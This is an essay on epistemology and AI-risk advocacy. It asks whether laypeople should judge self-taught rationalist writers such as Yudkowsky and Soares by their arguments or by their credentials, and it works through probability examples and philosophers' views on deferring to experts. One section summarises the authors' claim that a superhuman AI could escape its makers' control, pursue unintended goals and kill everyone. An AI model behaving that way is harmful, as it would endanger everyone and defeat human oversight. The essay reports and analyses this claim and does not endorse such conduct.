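# Judging arguments or trusting credentials: how self-taught writers on AI risk are heard

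## The rationalist community, its self-taught writers and the public they address

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who try to reason better, so that they hold truer beliefs and reach their goals more often. It formed in the 2000s around a few blogs, chiefly LessWrong, and first became prominent in the San Francisco Bay Area. Members study probability theory and cognitive biases, the systematic errors people make when judging evidence. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many members believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone. Some of the writers who have done most to spread that warning have no advanced degree in the subject, or no degree at all.

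The rationalist community's interest in reasoning comes with a rule, the argument norm, that people should judge a claim by the argument for it and not by the speaker's status. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, defended a version of it in his essay "Argument Screens Off Authority". Most people outside the community cannot check the technical arguments about AI, so they go by who is speaking instead.

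### LessWrong and MIRI

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality whose main contributors from November 2006 were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky wrote about a post a day there for two or three years, on probability, biases, science and AI. In February 2009 he used those posts to launch LessWrong, a site where other people could publish too. Readers call the essays "the Sequences", and a 2015 ebook collects more than 300 of them. In 2010 Yudkowsky began to serialise *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length work of fan fiction. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had found the site through it.

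In *Rationalists*, a critical primer on the movement, Kleske (2026) describes its adherents as mostly self-taught programmers and philosophers. In a 2023 survey of 558 LessWrong users, however, most had at least a bachelor's degree, and most worked in computing, engineering or another technical field. Both descriptions may be right, since an engineering graduate can be self-taught in philosophy. The movement's founder, who never went to university, is unusual in the community.

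The worry about AI is older than the website. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, dates its founding to 2000, when Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, set it up as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original goal was to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. According to *Book Review*, Transformer's review of his 2025 book, Yudkowsky later came to see that a superhuman AI might escape its makers' control and kill people. By 2005 the institute had moved to Silicon Valley and was working on those dangers, which scientists in the field largely ignored. It took its present name in 2013. Yudkowsky was therefore already working on AI risk when he began to blog about clear thinking, and his readers learned about both subjects from him.

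For most of its history, MIRI did technical research, and its natural audience was people in or near the field. In 2023 it turned towards policymakers and the general public, and it now says its priority is to "inform the world about the situation and what needs to be done". This new audience has not read the Sequences and has never agreed to judge arguments rather than credentials.

### Three writers and their training

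Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in 1979, left school around the eighth grade and never attended high school or university. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), the transcript of a podcast interview, he said that a mental or perhaps physical "crash" around puberty had left him without the stamina for a full day of classes, so he taught himself instead. He expected to go into evolutionary psychology or neuroscience, then found probability theory and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), and he now calls himself a decision theorist.

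Yudkowsky does have some scholarly recognition. Oxford University Press published two chapters by him in a 2008 volume on global catastrophic risks, and a standard undergraduate textbook on AI, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discusses his views. Some people in the industry also listened to him despite his missing diploma. In a 2025 New York Times profile, reprinted by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*, Kevin Roose recounts that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called him "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". But these people were already excited by AI, and several of them took up Yudkowsky's ideas about the technology's promise more than his warning.

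Nate Soares, born in 1989, earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and economics at George Washington University in 2011. He worked at Microsoft and Google before joining MIRI in 2014, and became its executive director in 2015 and its president in 2023. He has the usual training of a software engineer but lacks the doctorate that people expect of a scientist. *The Journal of Philosophy* nevertheless published a paper on decision theory by him and Benjamin Levinstein in 2020. He and Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which presented their case to general readers.

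Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Siskind, a psychiatrist in the Bay Area. He became one of LessWrong's most popular writers and in 2013 started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, on medicine, philosophy, politics and the future. In June 2020 he took it down because the New York Times was preparing an article that would reveal his real name. According to Kleske, over 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan. He returned under his own name in January 2021 with a successor blog, Astral Codex Ten, and the newspaper still ran its article. His medical training gives readers a reason to trust him on antidepressants that they do not have when he writes about AI.

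"Self-taught" therefore has to mean self-taught about AI risk. The term covers a man with no secondary schooling, an engineer without a doctorate and a physician writing outside medicine. A reader who cares about credentials might well treat the three differently.

### Why they expect disaster

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies are trying to build AI that outdoes people at every kind of thinking, and that such a system could also overpower humanity. They say nobody knows how to give it a chosen goal and make sure that it keeps that goal, so it would probably end up with aims that its makers never intended. They conclude that, in pursuing those aims, it would take the resources that people need to live, or remove people as an obstacle, and everyone would die.

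Common sense can help an ordinary reader judge the link between intelligence and power, but it is less useful for judging the claims about an AI's goals. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky told Harris that it is "technically difficult" to get an AI to have a particular set of goals and keep them, and a reader would have to know how engineers train these systems to judge that. He also admitted that even the idea that one may think of a powerful AI as trying to do something rests on a chain of reasoning that is "not short", and said he would want to add a "giant pack of careful definitions and explanations" to Harris's summary.

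Informed readers disagree about the final step of the argument. Transformer's reviewer, who shares much of the authors' alarm, thought they had not shown why an AI with strange goals would have to exterminate people, and pointed out that humans keep monkeys around. A commenter replied that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species. A newcomer who reads this exchange learns that the point is disputed but learns little about who is right.

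The authors also ask for a great deal. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* reported that they do not offer slower development as a compromise and want even Safe Superintelligence, a company whose name emphasizes safety, to shut down. Voters and legislators who hear this have to decide whether to believe the authors, and few have the weeks needed to work through the argument.

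### What a stranger learns from a credential

A layperson is someone without the training to check the technical argument in question, so a heart surgeon is a layperson about AI. Deference means believing something because someone who seems to know better believes it. A credential is a sign of expertise that the public can check, such as a degree, a position, a prize or peer-reviewed work.

Credentials help laypeople decide whom to defer to. A stranger can confirm a doctorate in computer science, for example, in a few minutes without understanding the thesis. The degree is also hard to fake, because earning it honestly takes years and one call to the university can expose a lie. Examiners who understood the thesis read it and could have failed it, so the stranger benefits from a test he could not have set himself. An argument on its own gives him much less. If he cannot follow it, he cannot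 tell whether it is sound or just fluent nonsense, which is easy to produce.

However, the examiners may not have tested what the stranger wants to know. A doctorate is evidence that its holder was competent in a field when examined, but it does not guarantee that what the holder says next is right. Credentials match the question even less closely than usual when the subject is AI risk. When Yudkowsky took up the problem, no university could have certified him in it, because the discipline did not exist. MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to work on aligning smarter-than-human AI (making it do what its makers intend) as a technical problem. A professor of machine learning has proved that she can build systems that learn, which surely bears on how well anyone can steer them, but no examiner has tested her on how a machine cleverer than humans would behave.

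So a stranger should give Yudkowsky's lack of a degree less weight than a surgeon's, but still some weight, because no examiner ever had the chance to fail him. A layperson also can't quickly tell him from the many other self-taught people with a grand theory, most of whom are wrong.

### Three claims to keep apart

These facts suggest three claims that need different evidence. The first is that rationalists disregard status while the public relies on it. The second is that this difference makes rationalists come across as arrogant or as members of a cult. The third is that rationalists have had to learn how to reach the public despite it.

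The norm of judging arguments on their merits conflicts with the public's habit of trusting credentials and judging the person who makes the argument. For example, according to Roose in DT Next, Yudkowsky at first resisted being profiled because he thinks rational people should care about ideas, not personalities. Newspaper readers, however, reasonably want to know about someone who predicts that AI will kill them. If the norm applies only to people who can check the argument, a layperson who defers to experts doesn't violate it, and the conflict may be smaller than it seems. Probability theory and philosophy are relevant to whether the norm is limited in this way. Forecasting records can help show whether self-taught writers or credentialed experts have more often made correct predictions. Experiments that vary an argument's source and quality separately can test whether the public has this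 habit, and how strongly. Surveys help too, but they record whom people say they trust, and people may act differently.

**The conflict makes these writers seem arrogant or cult-like.** This is a claim about causes, and it is the hardest of the three to establish. Published reactions and the testimony of members and former members can show that people have formed these impressions. They are much weaker evidence that missing credentials, or the disregard for credentials, produced them, because other explanations lie close at hand:

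- *Manner.* Roose writes that Yudkowsky can be "arrogant and abrasive" and that some of his own followers would like a more polished spokesperson. Those followers are hardly likely to be holding his schooling against him. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met Yudkowsky as a teenager, recalls that he seemed to think nobody else on the planet was smart enough to create human-level AI.
- *The message.* Roose traces the label "crank" to Yudkowsky's blunt talk of doom. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer mentions that Yudkowsky never attended college, but his opening complaint is about smart people who believe preposterous things. His other example is Francis Collins, a geneticist and director of the National Institutes of Health, who believes in the resurrection of Jesus. Collins's credentials did not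 spare him.
- *Conduct.* Leslie (2025), in *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley*, uses the word "cult" for a few splinter groups because of how they behaved, and calls rationalism itself admirable in many ways.

The effect of credentials would be easiest to isolate if a professor and a self-taught writer gave the same warning in much the same tone. Real cases only approximate this, because famous scientists who warn about AI usually say something milder and say it differently.

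The evidence on whether the writers' attempts to bridge the gap have worked is mostly case histories. These cannot show what would have happened without the attempts, and during the same years AI improved enough to alarm people who had never heard of MIRI. The answer also depends on what counts as working, since a campaign can win attention without persuading anyone, or persuade people without changing policy. Yudkowsky told Roose that he would call the book a success if it had something to do with an international treaty that shut AI down, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". The book was on the New York Times bestseller list within three weeks of publication, but no such treaty exists.

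## The probability argument for ignoring a speaker's status

Yudkowsky gave his reasons for the argument norm in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a short essay from December 2007. He accepted that a speaker's status is evidence and used ordinary probability theory to argue that it stops mattering once the listener has the argument itself. The mathematics is correct, but it applies in full only to a listener who can judge arguments perfectly. By the same mathematics, a listener who can barely judge them should come close to deferring to the speaker's status.

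### Two scenarios and a sprinkler

Yudkowsky imagines a listener named Arthur. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent who is sometimes psychotic, each tell Arthur something surprising about rocks, and neither gives a reason. Going only by who is speaking, Arthur thinks Barry is 90% likely to be right and Charles 10%.

Next, David and Ernie each make a surprising claim about physics. David explains his in detail and gives references, while Ernie's explanation relies on several steps that must be taken on faith. Both say they could not explain their claims better to anyone. Arthur gives David's claim a 90% chance of being true and Ernie's 10%, so a good argument seems to count exactly as much as a good reputation.

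Arthur then asks for the information he hasn't heard yet. He learns that Barry and Charles make equally good technical cases, with references that check out, and that David and Ernie have similar credentials, whether strong or weak. Yudkowsky thinks Barry's lead over Charles should now almost disappear, while David's lead over Ernie should stay large. A speaker's authority adds little once a listener fully knows the argument, though the argument is still worth hearing when the listener already knows the speaker's authority.

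He explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. The sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time when the sprinkler is running, and the sprinkler runs for 10% of the night. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, whether or not they also know that it is night, because night matters only by making a running sprinkler more likely.

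Probability theorists say that one fact screens off a second when knowing the first makes the second uninformative about a third. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) takes the idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach and illustrates it with a detective. Fingerprints are evidence of guilt because they suggest the suspect was at the scene. If the detective already knows the suspect was there during the crime, the prints add no further evidence of guilt.

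Whether one fact screens off another depends on what causes what. In Yudkowsky's contrasting example of two dice, Arthur learns nothing about the second die from seeing a six on the first. But if he also learns that the total is seven, he knows that the second die shows a one. Knowing the total makes the first die informative because the total is an effect of both dice and does not lie on a causal path between them.

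### From truth to argument to expert

For argument and authority, Yudkowsky draws a chain like the sprinkler's:

truth → quality of the argument → expert belief

If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts notice them and come to believe it. ("In theory!", he adds.) A person who knows only that an expert believes the claim can reason backwards, from the expert to the probable existence of good evidence and from there to the probable truth of the claim. A person who can see how good the argument is can skip the expert:

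P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The vertical bar means "given". Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why the two sides are equal:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument) × P(expert | argument, truth) / P(expert | argument)

In the chain, the expert responds only to the argument. Given an argument of a certain quality, the expert is therefore as likely to believe a false claim as a true one, so the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and cancel. This result depends on the assumption that whether the claim is true can affect the expert's belief only through the argument that the listener has also seen.

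Yudkowsky named several limits to the argument. Arthur has to know enough to follow the technical arguments, since "otherwise they're just impressive noises". A good authority is also more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, which Arthur can't discover by studying the argument itself. Some steps need a feel for the subject that takes decades to acquire. Yudkowsky therefore thought that when he and E. T. Jaynes, a physicist known for his work on probability, say the same thing about that subject, people should trust Jaynes slightly more. He insisted on "slightly", writing that "algebra trumps authority" and that he had found a small error in one of Jaynes's books.

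So under the norm as its best-known defender stated it, laypeople need not ignore credentials when they cannot follow the argument. Algebra is also the easiest case for him, because anyone who has learned it can check a line with certainty. Few steps in the argument that AI will kill everyone can be checked that way.

### The same rule for a skilled reader and a layperson

Real readers can judge arguments, but imperfectly. An invented example shows how much their skill matters. Of 10,000 claims, 20% are true. Sound arguments support 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. "Sound" here means that a perfect judge would find no fault in the argument. Logicians use the word more strictly, but here a false claim can have a sound argument because honest evidence sometimes misleads.

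- Of the 2,000 true claims, 1,600 have sound arguments and 400 have unsound ones.
- Of the 8,000 false claims, 1,600 have sound arguments and 6,400 have unsound ones.

There are as many sound arguments against the claim as for it, so even a perfect judge who finds an argument sound should give the claim only a 50% chance of being true.

A skilled reader finds 95% of sound arguments convincing and 5% of unsound ones. She is convinced by arguments for 1,540 true claims (1,520 sound arguments and 20 unsound) and 1,840 false claims (1,520 sound and 320 unsound). When an argument convinces her, she should therefore give its claim a 46% probability of being true (1,540 / 3,380).

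An expert who endorses 90% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones then reviews the arguments that convinced the listener. The expert endorses the arguments for 1,370 of the true claims (1,368 sound and 2 unsound) and 1,400 of the false ones (1,368 sound and 32 unsound). The endorsement raises the listener's belief only slightly, to 1,370 / 2,770, or 49%.

Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 claims are true, and that a layperson finds 60% of sound arguments convincing and 50% of unsound ones. He is convinced by the arguments for 1,160 true claims (960 sound arguments and 200 unsound) and 4,160 false ones (960 sound and 3,200 unsound). When an argument convinces him, his belief in the claim should be 1,160 / 5,320, or 22%, hardly more than the 20% he started with. Of the arguments that convince him, an expert endorses 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones, which support 884 true claims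 and 1,184 false ones. The expert's endorsement should therefore raise the layperson's belief to 884 / 2,068, or 43%, nearly double what it was.

| Reader | Argument convinces the reader | Expert also endorses it | Expert rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Skilled reader | 46% | 49% | 28% |
| Layperson | 22% | 43% | 8% |
| Someone who has not read the argument | 20% (no change) | 42% | 8% |

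All of them follow the same rule, weighting each piece of evidence by its reliability, so the skilled reader relies mostly on the argument and the layperson mostly on the expert. Reading the argument gives the layperson a gain of about one percentage point over just asking the expert.

The last column gives the argument norm less support, and it is the relevant one for a self-taught writer whose conclusions many specialists reject. When the expert rejects an argument that convinced the skilled reader, her belief falls from 46% to 28%. The expert endorses 82% of the arguments that convince her, so she learns little from an endorsement. A rejection is a surprise, and since the expert is nearly as good a judge as she is, she should now think the argument is about as likely to be sound as not. Only the perfect judge can disregard the expert in both cases. Yudkowsky's equation starts from the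 actual quality of the argument, while a real reader has only her impression of it.

The calculation also assumes that the reader and the expert make unrelated mistakes. If the same fallacies fool both of them, an endorsement is weaker evidence than the table indicates. Readers also have to know which row of the table applies to them. A layperson who wrongly thinks he is a skilled reader will give a conclusion a 46% probability when he should give it 22%, and he can't detect the error from how convinced he feels.

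### Evidence outside the argument

Yudkowsky's fellow blogger Robin Hanson objected in the comments on *Argument Screens Off Authority* that people rarely give full technical cases to listeners who can follow them, and often present only a small part of what convinced them. Another commenter made the related point that Yudkowsky's diagram used one label for both the argument that persuaded the expert and the argument the expert passes on, which always differ a little.

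If the expert has evidence that the argument omits, the equation fails even for someone who judges the argument perfectly. Suppose the judge has found an argument sound and gives its claim a 50% chance of being true. The expert also knows of experiments that the argument leaves out, and because of them endorses 90% of such claims that are true and 45% of those that are false. An endorsement should now raise the judge's belief to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.45), or 67%. A rejection should lower it to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.55), or 15%. An engineer who trains AI systems may well have seen behaviour that no essay mentions, and a reader can judge that evidence only if the engineer describes it.

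Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's point was "surely true". He still thought it wiser, as a general habit, to rely more on argument, because people usually trust authority too much when they can partly assess an argument themselves. Experts copy one another, he said, and errors in mathematics go unnoticed. He made an exception for global warming, where there are so many observations that a person who tries to check them will do even worse than one who tries to choose an authority. A layperson could reasonably apply the same exception to AI risk, but specialists are divided on that subject, so there is no agreed expert view to defer to as there is in climate science.

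### Arguments selected to persuade

The illustration also assumes that arguments reach readers at random, but in public debate people mostly hear arguments that have already convinced others. Suppose an advocate tries ten versions of an argument on people just like the skilled reader and publishes one that works. Each unsound version has a 5% chance of convincing them. If the versions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Sound arguments almost always succeed. When the published version convinces the skilled reader, she should give the claim only a 30% probability. An endorsement from an expert who is as hard to fool as before would raise that to 46%, so she needs the expert much more than she did, even though her skill is unchanged.

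Seventeen years after the essay, a commenter wrote that popular cranks are often better at explaining and debating than the experts they oppose, and that their audiences wrongly believe they know enough to judge. One flaw can ruin an argument, and a partial check may miss it. The commenter thought that much of the public now trusts experts too little, the opposite of what Yudkowsky had assumed in 2007.

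Yudkowsky and his colleagues have been presenting their case for about twenty years. In that time critics have been able to look for mistakes, but the speakers have also been able to learn which phrasings work. A newcomer can't easily tell how much of the argument's force comes from surviving criticism and how much from practiced phrasing. Credentials offer only limited protection, because an advocate can select experts as well as phrasings. If ten experts judge independently and each endorses 10% of unsound arguments, an advocate who asks all ten about an unsound argument has a 65% chance of finding at least one who will endorse it.

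### Whether the asymmetry is assumed

Another commenter liked Yudkowsky's conclusion but could find no support for it in the essay. The commenter said that rearranging a few words would give an equally plausible argument that authority screens off evidence. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky had assumed that evidence makes authorities believe things, whereas for medieval scholastics, authority made something count as evidence. Yudkowsky replied that his goal was truth and that he had "no use for Scholasticism", which does not answer the objection. Someone else replied, more convincingly, that experts often change their beliefs because of evidence, but their beliefs never change the evidence.

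That reply establishes the direction of causation, but not which fact a particular reader can ignore, since no reader observes the quality of an argument directly. In the illustration, a layperson who knows the expert's verdict moves only from 42% to 43% when the argument also convinces him. For him, authority almost completely screens off argument, even though the expert's belief is still an effect of the evidence. The commenter was right that the reverse case exists, but which case applies depends on how well the reader can judge arguments.

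### What a judgement does to the evidence for it

Weatherson considers a person who weighs some evidence and reaches a conclusion. She now has both the evidence and the fact that she, a generally sensible person, reached that conclusion. She might count both. She might hold that the evidence makes her judgement redundant, which is closely related to Yudkowsky's view. Or she might hold that her judgement makes the evidence redundant, a principle that Weatherson calls "Judgments Screen Evidence" and argues is false.

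Weatherson thinks a popular rule about disagreement depends on this principle. The rule says that when two equally reliable people disagree, each should give the other's verdict the same weight as their own. The philosopher David Christensen's example is two friends who split a restaurant bill with a 20% tip and get different answers. Christensen thinks each should become about equally confident in both. In Weatherson's version, the bill is $70, and one friend gets $42 and the other $45. Half the bill is $35, and the tip adds $7, for a total of $42. The two verdicts may cancel out, but the friend who said $42 still has this arithmetic as evidence for that answer.

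Weatherson also shows that the principle undermines itself. If a judgement replaces the evidence for it, the person must then judge on the basis of that judgement, and the new judgement replaces the old one in turn, until she has no evidence left. One could stop after the first step, but he sees no good reason to stop there rather than at the original evidence.

This gives the argument norm some support, since a good argument still counts when an opponent rejects it. But the support is weaker than it looks, because refuting the principle does not show that evidence makes judgements redundant. Both might count. Weatherson's best cases are also very simple. If everyone knows that a basket holds two apples and two oranges, someone who says it holds four pieces of fruit should not give way to someone who says five. He thinks some modesty and deference can prevent foolish errors on complicated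 questions with intricate arguments on each side, and the case for AI catastrophe is clearly such a question.

Weatherson separates what to believe from what to do. In another of Christensen's examples, a doctor prescribes a drug and then hears from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. Weatherson thinks the doctor should go on believing the diagnosis that the medical evidence supports, but may still have to get it checked before treating the patient. A legislator whom Yudkowsky has convinced could likewise want a second opinion before voting to shut down an industry. But the doctor knows which course is cautious, and in the dispute over AI people disagree about that too.

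### Replacing one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's rule. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she argues for what she calls preemption: when an authority believes something, that fact "replaces my other reasons" for or against it and "is not simply added to them". This applies when a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out herself. Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, and one of her aims was to defend the teaching authority of institutions such as the Catholic Church. Her thesis closely resembles epistemic modesty, the view that one should largely adopt the opinion of the relevant experts even against one's own reasoning.

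Zagzebski's main argument, also from Raz, is about track records. An investor who follows a better-informed adviser except when his own hunches are strong will do worse over time than one who always follows the adviser. The philosopher Arnon Keren objected that believers, unlike investors, can suspend judgement, and that this may be safer when they disagree with an expert. Zagzebski answered that the expert can suspend judgement too, so the layperson should follow the expert in suspending judgement as well as in believing.

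In their workshop abstract *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann explain why replacing one's reasons might make sense. A layperson who learns what an authority believes has good reason to think that this belief comes from a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence. If he added his own reading, he would be counting the same evidence again, less competently. In the illustration, the layperson loses one percentage point by dropping his own reading.

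The better a reader is at judging arguments, the more she loses by discarding her own judgment. A reader slightly worse than the expert might find 85% of sound arguments convincing and 15% of unsound ones. When an argument convinces her and the expert endorses it, she should give the claim a 48% probability, compared with 42% if she discards her own reading. Raz's investor does badly because he overrules his adviser, but this reader does better by combining the two opinions. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), by Christoph Jäger, argues against preemption along these lines and calls it most troubling when the person and the authority already agree. A student who has proved a theorem and then hears that her professor believes it too would have to replace her proof with the professor's word as her reason for believing it.

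Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, softened this a little by writing that the replaced reasons do not vanish and that a person can still use them for questions outside the authority's range. Anne Baril raises a different worry in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book. She suggests that some people may live better by working out important beliefs for themselves, especially in morals and religion. Many rationalists would probably say the same of beliefs about existential risk.

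Zagzebski also argues that a group, like a person, has to extend to others the trust it places in itself. How outsiders see the group is therefore evidence about the group, and members need reasons to reject it. If a community's belief is rational, rational people elsewhere should in principle be able to recognise that, though in practice this may be difficult when the belief rests on technical work. Even so, on her view rationalists could not dismiss their reputation for arrogance merely because the outsiders who see them that way have no credentials in AI.

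Preemption doesn't help a layperson until he has decided who the authority is. On AI risk, he has to choose between professors who disagree with one another and a self-taught writer who has spent longer on the question than most of them. He is unable to judge their arguments, so he needs another way to choose. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has proposed tests for laypeople choosing between experts.

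## Philosophical arguments for relying on experts, and the rationalist replies

Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which sets out those tests, is partly an answer to *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), in which the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a rational layperson often has to take an expert's word without being able to check it. Rationalists disagree about how much to defer to experts, and some of the best arguments for deference come from within their community.

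### Why thinking for oneself can be irrational

Hardwig began with beliefs he held without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could have investigated any one of them, but not all. He might never have managed to check some of them, because he had struggled badly with first-year calculus and doubted that he could ever follow the evidence for relativity.

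Hardwig thought a layperson could rationally believe a claim without evidence about the claim itself, because he can have good grounds for thinking that an expert has good grounds for it. For example, he may have evidence that the expert has done the necessary research. The layperson may raise a good objection, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether it is good. Hardwig therefore thought the layperson had to accept their ruling even if the objection still seemed good to him. He concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself".

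Scientists also rely on other people's expertise for most of what they believe. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups searched more than two million pictures to find and measure 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Nobody could follow the norm of judging arguments rather than credentials for every belief, and a LessWrong writer who cites an experiment he hasn't rerun is also deferring to others.

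Hardwig made exceptions to the rule that laypeople should defer to experts. They may refuse if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. If the experts disagree and laypeople can't rank them, they should suspend judgement or admit that they are choosing on a non-rational basis. If they can't find out who the experts are, they have nobody to defer to. These exceptions matter for AI risk because many of the best-informed people work for companies that sell AI, specialists disagree, and it is unclear who counts as an expert on extinction. Hardwig would probably advise laypeople to suspend judgement. That advice is less useful to legislators than to newspaper readers, because legislators have to vote on AI bills even when they are undecided.

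The philosopher Michael Huemer asked in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005) which method gives people the most true beliefs and the fewest false ones. He compared believing what most experts believe ("credulity"), forming no opinion ("skepticism") and weighing the arguments for oneself ("critical thinking"). Suppose one device detects some property correctly 80% of the time and another 60%. Anyone who could use only one would choose the more accurate device, and Huemer thinks the same holds when the less accurate one is their own judgement.

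People can use both. If the devices make unrelated errors and the property is as likely as not to be present, two positive readings make its presence 86% likely. If the better device reads yes and the worse one no, the figure is 73%. The worse device should therefore affect how confident one is, but never which answer one favours. Huemer adds that people tend to overrate their own impressions, and he thinks this danger outweighs the small gain from using both. He recommends credulity where experts agree. Where they don't, he recommends skepticism, because an amateur probably won't settle a question that experts couldn't.

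He also asks professors to imagine a sincere student who has passed a course in critical thinking, studies a hard question in ethics, and announces the answer. Few professors would adopt that answer on the student's word. But if they don't trust the method when the student uses it, it is hard to see why the student should. The same problem arises for a LessWrong reader who has spent a month studying AI risk and come away convinced. If a stranger shouldn't give his conclusion much weight, he needs a reason to give it more.

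Huemer accepts that critical thinking may be best when nobody has publicly discussed a question, or when many experts have not seriously tried to think it through, perhaps out of bias. An amateur who appeals to the experts' bias also needs reason to think he is less biased. In 2005, when few AI researchers had looked at the dangers of superhuman AI, Yudkowsky could plausibly have claimed an exception. Many have since looked at them and they disagree, so a reader who follows Huemer today should probably be undecided.

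### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman was less willing to leave the layperson undecided. He asked how a novice, while remaining a novice, could have good reason to trust one supposed expert more than another, and he listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the rivals give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge the rivals, including formal credentials
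- the rivals' interests and biases
- the rivals' track records

Much of an expert's case consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check. But if one speaker in a debate answers every point and the other leaves points unanswered, the novice can infer that the more responsive speaker probably knows more. A self-taught writer can pass this test without a diploma. Goldman warns, however, that quick and smooth answers may only reflect practice at debating. An expert may also leave a theory unanswered because he thinks it isn't worth answering, and a spectator can't easily tell this from having no answer.

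**Agreement.** A crowd of supporters is only impressive if they are partly independent of one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and uses Bayes' theorem to show that they add nothing to his word. Let H be the claim, X the fact that one expert believes it, and Y the fact that a second person does. The strength of their joint support is a ratio:

P(X, Y | H) / P(X, Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

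If the second person is as likely to follow the expert when H is false as when it is true, the last bracket equals 1 and has no effect. Suppose an expert believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Her belief raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 80%. If a second expert, equally reliable and judging independently, also believes the claim, the probability rises to 94%. If the second person instead copies the first expert seven times in ten, whether she is right or wrong, the probability stays at 80%, even with a hundred such followers.

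Many people on LessWrong learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky. Their agreement adds to his case to the extent that they would have noticed if he was wrong. Goldman does give weight to someone who hears an expert's reasons, looks for objections the expert missed and ends up agreeing, but an outsider can't easily tell such a person from a follower. The same caution applies to professors who dismiss the danger because their colleagues do. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule and thinks its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement does seem to count for something in some cases, such as when she chose her teacher carefully, which gives some evidence that the teacher is worth following.

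Goldman treats credentials as one way in which experts appraise each other. Examiners certify students who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that the examiners consider basic. A degree is therefore partly a sign of agreement with the examiners, which is a problem for a writer who thinks the field is making a basic mistake. Publication is another form of appraisal. Yudkowsky's Oxford chapters and Soares's journal paper show that qualified people found some of their work worth publishing, though Soares's paper is about decision theory and isn't evidence that he understands how machines learn.

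**Interests.** Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A layperson can often find out who pays an expert, and in this dispute the larger sums are on the side of building AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares have interests too, since they work for an institute that exists because of the danger and would lose much of their standing if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Goldman worries most about a bias that a whole field shares, because it also makes the field's agreement and credentials less reliable. A sceptic could suspect rationalists of the same kind of shared bias that they suspect in AI researchers.

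Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess today may become easy to check later. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Yudkowsky's central claim about AI can't be checked this way in time to be useful. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to check his prediction, and if it hasn't yet, he can say that it still might. A layperson has to look at his smaller predictions instead and decide how much they resemble the large one.

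### When being convinced is weak evidence

Goldman's novice knows that he can't judge the experts' arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) described finding out that he was such a novice. A friend in business had complained that he couldn't hire people who would accept a conclusion once someone had proved it to them, and added that much of the purpose of the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist training organisation, was to find or create such people. Alexander agreed at first, but decided a few hours later that this "would be the worst idea ever".

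When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of pseudohistory, and found him obviously right. He then read the rebuttals and could not believe he had been so stupid. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and so on for several more rounds. This stopped when he read other cranks, who were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky but contradicted him and one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and chose to believe the professors of archaeology. He reasoned that if false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence, and he should keep the opinion he started with.

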